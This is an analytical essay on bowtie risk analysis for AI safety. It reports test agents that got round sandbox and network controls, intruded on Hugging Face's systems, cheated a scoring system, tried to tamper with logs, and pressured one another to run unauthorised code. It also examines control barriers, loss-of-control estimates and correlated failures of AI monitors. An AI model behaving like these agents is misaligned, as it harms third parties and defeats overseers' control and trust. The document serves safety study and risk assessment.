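- **11–13 July:** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **19 July:** An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation, and OpenAI began to stop the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected the activity to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face.

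OpenAI said in a talk at a security conference that it found out its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The following table takes the renewed internet access on 8 July as the top event.

| Safeguard | Side | What happened |
|---|---|---|
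| Isolation of the test environment | Preventive | Agents got round it |
| Controls on outgoing traffic | Preventive | They blocked an agent on 9 July, but the agent then bypassed them |
| Safeguards used in OpenAI's products | Preventive | They were not in place during the test |
| Alert and on-call staff, 27 June | Preventive | The alert worked, but staff let the run continue |
| Repairs of 5–6 July | Preventive | They closed known routes, but agents found another |
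| OpenAI's monitoring and response after 8 July | Mitigating | It led to a stop only after the intrusion |
| Hugging Face's response | Mitigating | Hugging Face revoked credentials before OpenAI asked |

People at OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, six days before agents first compromised Hugging Face's live systems, so detection was not the main failure before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, the barrier failed at the decision about how to respond. The staff on call may have had an understandable reason for their decision, since a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce suspicious activity. This is a good argument for a written rule that unauthorised network activity automatically suspends a run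 until a named manager approves its return. Nobody on call would then have had to judge whether this case was serious.

The response on 5 July was more complete, because OpenAI detected the compromise, decided to intervene and took the service offline. But it repaired the service and then resumed testing two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although an internal team had seen it in May. They treated the incident more as damage to a system than as repeated boundary crossings by agents, which in bowtie terms meant restoring a barrier without investigating the threat.

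OpenAI had three days after 8 July in which it could have stopped the agents before they compromised Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI's alert came eleven days after the top event. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face's response could not prevent this, because revoking its credentials did not stop the agents.

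Placing the top event later would have hidden much of this. If the top event were "agents compromise another company", the eleven days without an alert would be split between the two sides of the bowtie, and stopping the agents on 9 July would count as prevention. If it were "nobody can regain control", the intrusion would count only as a near miss on the left side, even though another company had suffered a real attack.

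In Stix and colleagues' terms, the incident probably counts as loss of control under the European definition but not under the *International AI Safety Report*'s, because OpenAI could still stop the tests. Whether it was a deviation or something more serious depends partly on its cost, and OpenAI's account gives no figure to compare with the $1.4 billion boundary.

### How much outsiders checked

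OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It also invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on how the agents behaved. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

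However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July. The independent report therefore leaves out the warnings in May and June, the response on 5 July and the alert on 19 July. It is good evidence about the agents but not about the barriers that depended on OpenAI's staff. For those, the public record relies mainly on the account of OpenAI, whose own barriers failed. That account is unflattering in places, which makes it more credible, but an offshore regulator would want to interview the people on call.

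OpenAI also concludes that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This may be true, but detection alone was not enough on 27 June, so the guardrails would have been a barrier only if they had also stopped the run.

### The threat that was missing

The intrusion happened because the agents were trying to pass a test, a more ordinary cause than most of the threats in the published bowties. OpenAI identified 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and when permitted methods failed, they looked for answers elsewhere.

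Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI, most agents already had the correct answer but believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found it. It did not, so their later efforts gained no extra points.

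A useful threat for the left side of the bowtie would be "an agent cannot complete its task by permitted means and looks for others". Koessler and Schuett's version comes closest to covering it, because it includes the question of what access a model has and does not assume a particular motive. A developer could reduce this threat by redesigning the test to remove impossible tasks and to let an agent report, without penalty, that it cannot finish. The developer would still need barriers for agents that looked for other means anyway.

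The three published examples also assume a single model or agent. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board. One agent's discovery could help all the others, so a boundary had to withstand what they had learned together. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, another posted a message telling it to go ahead and giving it a six-minute deadline. A bowtie can include "agents share information without permission" as an escalation factor on the isolation barrier, but it has no good way to show one agent persuading another. This is one reason Koessler and Schuett suggest a system-theoretic method for complex cases.

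In response, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its own most advanced training runs, which reduced exposure to the hazard while it worked on the barriers. It also planned stricter isolation, less internet access, more monitoring of the models' reasoning and a more centralised response to incidents. Centralising the response addresses the decision that failed on 27 June, if someone has the authority to stop a test at once.

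The 2022 version includes a decision not to deploy the model as a preventive barrier. That barrier would have made no difference here, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model and it did its damage during a test. A bowtie of OpenAI's products would also have described the danger incorrectly, because it would have shown safeguards that were absent from the test. Internal testing needs its own bowtie, with a line for each safeguard that staff have switched off and a barrier to replace it.

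## Can a bowtie yield a probability of catastrophe?

A bowtie yields a number once someone gives every threat a frequency and every barrier a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Multiplying along each line and adding up the lines gives the frequency of the top event:

top events per year = sum over all threats of (threats per year × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …)

Suppose attackers try to get dangerous help from an AI model 20 times a year, and must get past three barriers with PFDs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The top event then happens 20 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 times a year, or once every five years on average. A second threat that arises only twice a year but faces a single barrier with a PFD of 0.1 would add another 0.2 events a year, as much as the first threat.

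The right side works the same way. If one mitigating barrier with a PFD of 0.25 stands between the top event and a catastrophe, 0.4 top events a year become 0.1 catastrophes a year. If catastrophes occur independently and at a constant rate, this frequency gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.1*t*) for at least one in *t* years, which is 9.5% for one year and 63% for ten.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses nearly the same formula for deliberate attacks, multiplying attacks per year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm it does. The chance of success is itself a product, with one factor for each stage of the attack. This product is exact if each factor is conditional on success at all the earlier stages. In a bowtie, the third barrier's PFD of 0.5 should therefore be its failure rate against attackers who have already beaten the first two. Analysts usually have only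 the failure rate from testing that barrier alone, so they use that and assume the barriers fail independently.

Calculating a probability from a bowtie takes a few minutes, and nearly all the difficulty is in finding the inputs. The process industries have done these calculations for decades, but their equipment is much easier to measure than an AI model.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is the industrial version of this calculation. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes it as a group of paths through a bowtie. The analyst lists the causes of one harmful outcome with their yearly frequencies, then multiplies these by the PFDs of the protection layers and by *conditional modifiers*, such as the chance that spilled fuel ignites or that someone is nearby. The company compares the result with the risk it will tolerate.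 If the result is too high, the gap shows how reliable an additional safety system would have to be.

The PFD of a piece of equipment can come from its failure rate and how often someone tests it. Slides by HSL (2016), the British government's Health and Safety Laboratory, give a simplified formula:

average PFD = rate of dangerous undetected failures × test interval / 2

The formula divides by two because a hidden fault has existed, on average, for half the test interval when a test finds it. A valve that develops such a fault once in 50 years and is tested every year has an average PFD of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. Testing it every two years doubles the PFD to 0.02.

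The failure rates come from the site's own records, reliability databases, manufacturers and published standards. Chambers and Pearson generally prefer the site's own records and warn about the other sources. Manufacturers may have tested a part in ideal conditions, and two databases that agree may have copied the same figure. Analysts used data from blowouts on offshore platforms to justify low chances of ignition at fuel depots. Some studies used a probability of 0.001 for human error, which specialists at the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), considered very low for an operator. One engineer did not know where his company's error probabilities came from, only that it had always used them.

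After the Buncefield explosion, companies sent HSE their calculations for overfilled fuel tanks. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them, seven in detail. The most common problem was that analysts had taken values from tables in a standard without adequate justification. Only one study tested how much its result depended on an assumption, and it varied a single input. The reviewers worked only from the paperwork, so some figures may have been better justified than they looked.

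One of these calculations, from an anonymous "Company G", shows how much a few choices matter. It lists four causes of an overfill:

- an operator who fails to monitor the tank (0.05 times a year)
- a faulty level instrument (0.2)
- a failure of the automatic gauging system (0.5)
- a faulty inlet valve (0.2)

These add up to 0.95 a year. The protection layers are a manual shutdown, an alarm with an operator's response, and an automatic valve trip, with PFDs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.42. If every layer applies to every cause, the tank overflows 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.048 times a year, or once in 21 years.

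However, the alarm depends on the gauging system, so it cannot help when that system has failed. Removing the alarm from that one line raises the total to 0.107 a year, or once in nine years. The company also made the final risk look ten times smaller by multiplying by 0.2 for staff training and 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, although the reviewers said that a LOPA should not give credit for either.

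An AI developer would have even less basis for calculating a probability. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can assess a power network by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not foresee. The HSL formula has no obvious equivalent for a classifier, which does not wear out between tests, but which anyone may be able to get past once one person shares a prompt that works.

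Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend estimating risk in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and writing down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

### Updating the numbers while a system runs

A LOPA also assumes that a barrier is equally reliable all the time. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, replaced the fixed numbers with functions that change as an autonomous vehicle's condition and surroundings change. They define a bowtie as a set of eight elements:

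| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Nodes, each an event or a barrier |
| C | Directed connections between nodes |
| f_t | Type of each node |
| h | Type of hazard |
| f_d | Description of each node |
| f_b | Probability that a barrier works in the current state |
| f_e | Frequency of an event in the current state |
| f_s | Severity class of each event |

The state consists of the faults present, the environment, and the readings from the vehicle's monitors. A bowtie must have exactly one top event, and lines may join or split only there. For a known state *s*, the frequency of the top event is the sum, over all threats, of the threat's frequency in *s* multiplied by (1 − f_b) for each barrier on its line. This is the same formula as before, except that every input now depends on *s*.

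The main test used a simulated car. The threats were crossing pedestrians and other vehicles in the car's path, and the top event was approaching an obstacle at an unsafe speed. A neural network that steered and braked using camera images was the preventive barrier against both threats. Automatic emergency braking, which relied on radar, was the mitigating barrier against a collision. Blurred or blocked cameras made the neural network less reliable, and rain degraded the radar.

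To estimate how well the neural network handled other vehicles, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulated scenarios that contained only that threat. For each yes-or-no condition, such as a blocked camera, they estimated the PFD as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2) for *k* failures in *n* trials. With this formula, the PFD is above zero even if the barrier never failed in the trials. For example, no failures in ten trials gives 1/12, or about 8%.

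The paper then compares the changing estimate with a fixed collision rate across 608 simulated outcomes. The fixed rate was the observed average of 0.829 collisions a minute, which could be calculated only afterwards. Even so, the changing estimate fitted the data better, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7 (higher is better). The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a "likelihood ratio", but it is the logarithm of that ratio, which is e^30.9, or about 26 trillion. The changing estimate tended to be too high when it exceeded one collision a minute.

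Each risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it needed raised the system's processing time from 24 to 217 milliseconds. In a second, preliminary test with a simulated underwater vehicle, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25% when a thruster degraded and fell to 15% after the vehicle adjusted its controls. Hartsell and colleagues were still validating those estimates when they published.

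ReSonAte assumes that barriers fail independently once the state is known. This is better than assuming they always fail independently, because bad weather can raise several PFDs at once. But when the state is uncertain, the published equations average the left and right sides of the bowtie separately, which ignores this shared effect. Suppose it rains half the time, the preventive barrier fails 40% of the time in rain and 10% in dry weather, and the mitigating barrier fails 50% of the time in rain and 10% in dry weather. Averaging each side first gives a 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% chance that both fail. Calculating the chance for each kind of weather and then averaging gives 10.5%.

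ReSonAte does not appear to have a direct successor for language models or AI agents, but other work shares its idea that a safety estimate should be updated when the system changes. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes giving each piece of evidence about a deployed AI system an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that changing a component invalidates the relevant evidence. Nobody has tested whether this improves decisions.

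ReSonAte's strongest feature is its use of repeated simulations to estimate how often failures occur, which would be difficult to reproduce for loss of control. Hartsell and colleagues could put a slow vehicle in front of the simulated car 300 times and count the failures. No simulator can run comparable trials of a highly capable AI trying to escape human control.

### An estimate of 12.8%

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) gives a median probability of 12.8% that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The preprint, posted in June and not yet peer reviewed, claims to be the first public estimate of this risk to combine a full bowtie with fault trees, event trees and simulation. Gomez had already tried simulation alone in a 2024 course project, *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the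 risk of loss of control*.

The bowtie has six threats. The table shows the preprint's most likely value for each input, and the last column multiplies them.

| Threat | Probability by 2070 (range) | Preventive barriers (PFD) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% (10–20%) | Containment (0.6); limits on computing and model size (0.4); scalable alignment (0.45) | 1.6% |
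| AI seeks power and resources | 18% (12–25%) | Red teaming and audits (0.5); international governance (0.55); limits on computing and model size (0.4) | 2.0% |
| AI only appears to share people's goals | 20% (15–30%) | Training to accept correction (0.6); interpretability and monitoring (0.5); scalable alignment (0.45) | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% (8–18%) | Oversight and updating of values (0.55); interpretability and monitoring (0.5); scalable alignment (0.45) | 1.5% |
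| AI subverts the off switch | 14% (10–20%) | Hardware failsafe (0.65); redundant off switches (0.6); limits on computing and model size (0.4) | 2.2% |
| People misuse AI as a weapon | 10% (5–15%) | Access control and licensing (0.45); international governance (0.55) | 2.5% |

"Scalable alignment" means techniques that would keep an AI's behaviour in line with human intentions even as it became much more capable. Before rounding, the contributions add up to 12.4%. The median is slightly higher because several of the threat ranges extend further upward than downward.

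The preprint uses *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. It gives each input a triangular distribution, in which the most likely value is the peak and the probability falls in a straight line to zero at the low and high ends. The simulation then works in this order:

1. It draws a random value for every threat and every PFD.
2. It multiplies the values along each line.
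3. It adds the six results to get one probability of losing control.
4. It repeats this 1,000 times.

The median is the middle of the 1,000 results, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Each run produces a probability and does not simulate whether an AI escapes. The preprint wrongly describes these probabilities as outcomes when it says that the barriers avoid loss of control in about 87% of simulations.

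Recalculating the result from the appendix confirms the central figure, so the arithmetic on the left side is sound, but the inputs are weaker. Several ranges in the appendix are marked as inferred, with no direct quotation to support them. The PFD for containment, for example, rests partly on role-playing experiments in which a person pretending to be an AI tries to persuade a guard to release it. Red teaming gets a PFD of 0.5 even though it cannot stop anything by itself. The barriers against subverting the off switch include more off switches, which resembles Company G's double counting.

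Some inputs also come from surveys and essays that estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. The preprint cites its result's agreement with expert estimates as support, but this agreement would be more persuasive if the inputs had come from other kinds of sources.

The preprint adds the six lines as though only one threat could occur, but at the top of their ranges the threat probabilities add up to 128%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. Treating the threats as independent would lower the total from 12.4% to 11.8%, so the choice of assumption makes little difference at the central values.

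The other assumption, that each barrier gets only one chance to stop a threat, matters more. The preprint gives each threat a single probability for the whole period to 2070. On the first line, the chance that all three barriers fail is 10.8%. If ten separate AI systems each made one independent attempt to get past them, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 68%.

### Why the interval is so narrow

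The preprint reports a sensitivity analysis, which varies one group of inputs at a time to see how much the result changes. Each test used 10,000 runs.

| Inputs moved to the ends of their ranges | Effect on the 12.8% estimate |
|---|---|
| All six threat probabilities | 8.2% to 17.9% |
| Scalable alignment | 11.5% to 14.1% |
| International governance | About 5–6% of the estimate in either direction |
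| Shutdown mechanisms | About 5–6% of the estimate in either direction |
| Access control and licensing | About 4% of the estimate in either direction |

Changing the threat probabilities alone moves the result across a range of almost ten percentage points, while the published interval for all the uncertainty together spans only 3.1 points. These results are compatible because the sensitivity test moves all six threats in the same direction, while the simulation draws each one separately, so low values for some threats usually offset part of the effect of high values for others. The sum of six independent inputs of similar size and uncertainty has a relative spread about 41% (1/√6) as large as that of each input.

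There is little reason to expect real errors to cancel like this. Most of the threats depend on how capable AI becomes by 2070, and the appendix derives some of their probabilities from the same forecasts. If those forecasts are too low, several of the threat probabilities will be too low together. If all six always rose and fell together while the barriers stayed at their average values, the 90% interval would run from 9.6% to 16.4%, more than twice the published width.

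The same thing happens where one type of barrier appears on several lines. Scalable alignment appears on three lines, and the simulation draws a separate PFD for each. In a single run, it might have a 37% chance of failing on one line and a 53% chance on another, although the uncertainty is about the same techniques. Drawing one value per run for each repeated type would widen the interval by roughly a fifth. The average would stay the same, because no type appears twice on one line.

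Moving every threat and PFD to the favourable end of its range gives 4.3%, and moving them all to the unfavourable end gives 30.1%. These cases are extreme, but they use only values within the preprint's ranges. The preprint also cites a survey in which experts' estimates for a similar scenario ran from 10% to 80%. It acknowledges that its interval is strikingly narrow and that it did not model correlation, yet it treats the narrowness as a sign of robust results. Running the simulation a million times would only locate the ends of the same interval more precisely.

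Analysts can draw linked inputs instead of independent ones. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) combines Monte Carlo simulation with copulas, functions that control how strongly random values rise and fall together. Where there is no data for AI, it uses data from comparable phenomena. Both methods would make the estimated uncertainty more realistic, but analysts still have to decide how strong the links are and which phenomena are comparable.

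### A severity of 14 out of 10

The right side of the bowtie has a more serious problem. The preprint rates six consequences from 1 to 10 and reports an expected severity of 1.85, with a 90% interval of 1.75 to 1.96. It describes this score as conditional on the top event, meaning the average severity if people lose control of advanced AI. On that reading, losing control would usually have minor effects.

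But the stated formula multiplies the probability of the top event by the PFDs of the mitigating barriers and by the severity rating, then adds the products for all six consequences. The 1.85 therefore includes the 12.8% chance that people lose control. Dividing by that chance gives a conditional score of 14.5 (1.85 / 0.128), which exceeds the scale's maximum of 10.

The appendix makes it possible to check this without the published score.

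| Consequence | Severity | Chance that all its barriers fail | Severity × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 8 | 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 | 1.800 |
| Social and economic breakdown | 7 | 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 | 1.925 |
| Resource shortages | 8 | 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 | 1.800 |
| Permanent dominance of non-human values | 9 | 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 | 3.510 |
| Human disempowerment or extinction | 10 | 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.2275 | 2.275 |
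| Cascading global failures | 10 | 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 | 2.750 |
| Total | | | 14.060 |

Multiplying 14.06 by 0.128 gives 1.80, close to the published 1.85. The difference may arise because the simulation also varied the severity ratings. Either way, the published score is not conditional on the top event.

The total can exceed 10 because several consequences can happen at once and the calculation adds their ratings. For example, an infrastructure collapse plus resource shortages scores 16. A more meaningful conditional score would use only the worst consequence in each case. If the six consequences occur independently, this score would average about 7.9.

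The published interval does not fit the formula either. The top-event probability varies by about 12% on either side of its median, but the severity score varies by only about 6%. If each run had multiplied its own top-event probability by other uncertain values drawn independently, the score would have varied by at least as much as that probability. The simulation probably used a fixed top-event probability at this step, or a different formula from the one in the text.

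This undermines the preprint's claim that mitigation is effective in most scenarios and keeps average outcomes low to moderate. With the same inputs, and again assuming independence, at least one of the six consequences gets past its barriers in 85% of cases, and at least one with the maximum rating gets past them in 44%.

The related claim that barriers catch about 75% of the potential harm is closer to the appendix's figures. Without mitigating barriers, the six ratings would add up to 52 points, so the total of 14.06 is a 73% reduction. That percentage follows directly from the input PFDs. It would be evidence that mitigation works only if someone had measured those PFDs, and many of the barriers, such as a global emergency shutdown, do not yet exist.

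Averaging the ratings at all is also questionable, because a 10 for extinction is not just a little worse than a 9, and two consequences rated 5 do not equal one rated 10. Srivastava restricts this kind of expected-loss calculation to harms with a real unit, such as money or hours of outage. For ratings, he suggests reporting the probability of reaching a stated level. Here, that would be a 44% chance of a maximum-severity outcome if people lose control, or about 5.6% by 2070. Both figures are only as good as the preprint's inputs, but reporting them would not make loss of control look mild.

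### What the numbers can still be used for

Rough numbers sometimes put barriers in the right order, as analysts often say in their defense, but the order needs testing too. The preprint's sensitivity analysis ranks scalable alignment as the most influential type of barrier, with an effect on the estimate of about 10.5% in either direction. The analysis does not test limits on computing and model size, which also appear on three lines. The same test on those limits gives about 11.5%, which would put them first.

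The gap between the two is too small to guide spending, and it has little to do with AI. Every preventive barrier has a range of 0.1 on either side of its most likely PFD, so a type of barrier ranks higher if it appears on more lines or starts with a lower PFD. An analyst who had assigned containment a wider range might have found that it mattered most.

The threats are no easier to rank. Misuse has the lowest probability of the six but makes the second largest contribution, because its line has only two barriers instead of three. Its contribution would be the smallest if its probability were really 5%, and the largest if it were 15%. Whatever the true probability, a team can see from the diagram that misuse has fewer barriers and ask whether another is available.

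A ranking is useful when it stays the same across the plausible range of the inputs. In the example with 20 attempts a year, suppose a developer could either halve the PFD of the third barrier or add a fourth that stops three attempts in ten. The first option halves the number of top events on that line, and the second cuts it by 30%. The first option is better whether there are two attempts a year or 2,000, because the number of attempts cancels out. The developer still needs reasonable evidence for the improvement.

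The calculation can also run backwards, from a target to the barrier. If the developer wants no more than one top event in ten years from those 20 attempts, and trusts the first two PFDs, the third barrier may fail at most 25% of the time:

0.1 / (20 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.25

The team now only has to find out whether the third PFD is below 25%, instead of guessing its value. Eleven independent, realistic trials without a failure would show that with 95% confidence. If the team cannot run such trials, it knows which missing measurement the safety claim depends on.

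A calculated probability does not determine how much risk is acceptable. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell treats it as an input to a decision that also depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk. Two governments could agree on the 12.8% estimate and still disagree about whether to let development continue, though the present inputs also give them good reason to dispute the estimate.

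## Do bowties assume that barriers fail independently?

Multiplying the PFDs along one line of a bowtie assumes that the barriers fail independently. The diagram alone does not assume this, but a reader who counts the barriers on a line and feels safer with each one makes much the same assumption.

The chance that barriers A and B both fail is:

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

The second factor equals B's ordinary PFD only if a failure of A makes a failure of B no more or less likely. If the two tend to fail together, the product of their PFDs understates the probability that both fail. Two barriers with PFDs of 0.1 both fail 1% of the time if they are independent and 10% of the time if they always fail together. The error can grow with each further barrier.

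Partly because barriers are often not independent, IEC 31010 refers analysts who need numbers to fault trees, event trees or layer of protection analysis. But it warns that layer of protection analysis might also not account for shared failures, and that event trees can leave out shared components, power supplies and operators, which makes their results too optimistic. A fault tree can handle a shared part correctly, but only if the analyst knows about it and includes it.

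### How a small shared cause can dominate

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of two or more barriers from one shared cause. The beta-factor model is a standard way to estimate its effect. It assumes that a share β of each barrier's failures comes from causes that defeat all the barriers at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For three barriers with the same PFD, *q*:

P(all three fail) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)³

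The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes all three barriers fail, and the second is the probability that they all fail separately. If *q* is 0.1 and β is 0.1, the result is 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107. If the barriers were independent, it would be 0.001, so a shared cause behind a tenth of each barrier's failures makes the combined failure about eleven times more likely.

| β | Three barriers all fail | Four barriers all fail |
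|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |
| 0.1 | 0.0107 | 0.0101 |
| 0.5 | 0.0501 | 0.0500 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |

Even a β of 0.01 doubles the figure for three barriers. When β is 0.1, adding a fourth barrier reduces the risk by only 6%, although an independent one would reduce it by 90%. Making the three existing barriers more independent, so that β falls to 0.01, would reduce the risk by about 80%, which is much more than adding a fourth barrier would achieve.

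*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about two barriers. It suggests building them to measure different physical quantities and use different technologies, signal paths or power sources.

The beta-factor model is crude, since a real shared cause may defeat two barriers out of three, or only make each barrier less reliable. It also needs a value for β, which engineers can look for in the failure records of similar equipment. An AI developer would usually have to measure how often its own safeguards fail together.

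### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program. The programs would run side by side and vote, so that a mistake in one would not affect the result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how 27 programmers at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

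The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same research team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, even though their programs had no faulty part in common. This result concerns only independence, and Leveson's case against linear accident models is much broader.

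Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Using different languages did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

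Ron and colleagues also let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they present as strong evidence that redundancy is useful. However, if the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the average group would have failed only about 0.3 times.

Their finding that 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed is less impressive than it looks. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed individually, and 10,296 of the successful groups contained at least two of those 27. These groups would have succeeded however closely the other programs' mistakes matched.

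### Barriers that people trust too much

Barriers can also depend on one another because people believe an earlier one has worked. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Several barriers should have kept the oil and gas in the well: cement at the bottom, a pressure test to check the cement, monitoring for a kick (an unplanned flow of fluid into the well), and a blowout preventer to seal the well.

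Official inquiries and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins describe how these barriers relied on one another. Confidence in the cement made it easier to explain away an abnormal pressure test. Once the crew had accepted the test, they had less reason to watch the well closely. By the time they tried to seal the well, gas had passed the blowout preventer.

A diagram of the equipment would not show this dependence, because the cement and the blowout preventer share no parts. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its staff reviewed suspicious accounts less carefully because they trusted the model to refuse harmful requests.

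### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Many AI safeguards are themselves AI models, so it matters whether different models tend to be wrong about the same things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

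| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 42% | 60% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and in the first set, models with the same architecture did too. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A team that chose safeguards from different suppliers could therefore still get two that behave almost identically.

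Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues sorted models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

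They also tested AI judges, which are closer to a safeguard. Nine models marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. A judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). An AI monitor with the same bias might approve an agent's mistakes because it would have made them too.

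Both studies tested models that are now old, mostly on exam questions rather than attempts to cause harm. Goel and colleagues note that they have not established what makes a judge favour similar models. An analyst assessing barriers needs to know how often the second model fails when the first one does, whichever wrong answer it gives. This differs from how often both models choose the same wrong answer.

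*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates the difference. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

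Any one barrier can stop a harmful request, so barriers don't need a majority vote. Fifteen checkers that all failed together on only 1.6% of requests would be much better than one that failed on 9.5%, but they would still be far from independent. Even if each were wrong half the time, 15 independent checkers would all fail together on only 0.003% of requests. A system in which any checker can block a request would also refuse more harmless requests, since each checker could block one by mistake.

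### Measuring two safeguards together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures directly. The experiment used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, including 560 that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a live database. The safeguards were four language models acting as judges and a set of 174 rules that matched patterns in the text of an action.

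| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges failed together almost five times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 0.46. The rules and the judge failed nearly independently, probably because matching patterns in text is very different from interpreting what an action would do.

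Yang converts these results into the number of independent layers that would miss the same share of actions:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

By this measure, the two judges count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules and judge together count as about 2.1. A value slightly above two means the pair did a little better than expected if the two failed independently, which can happen by chance.

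A safeguard's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, counting an action sent to a person for review as missed. The added rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but stopped none of the dangerous actions that had got past any group of three judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions by itself, but stopped two or three that had got past each group.

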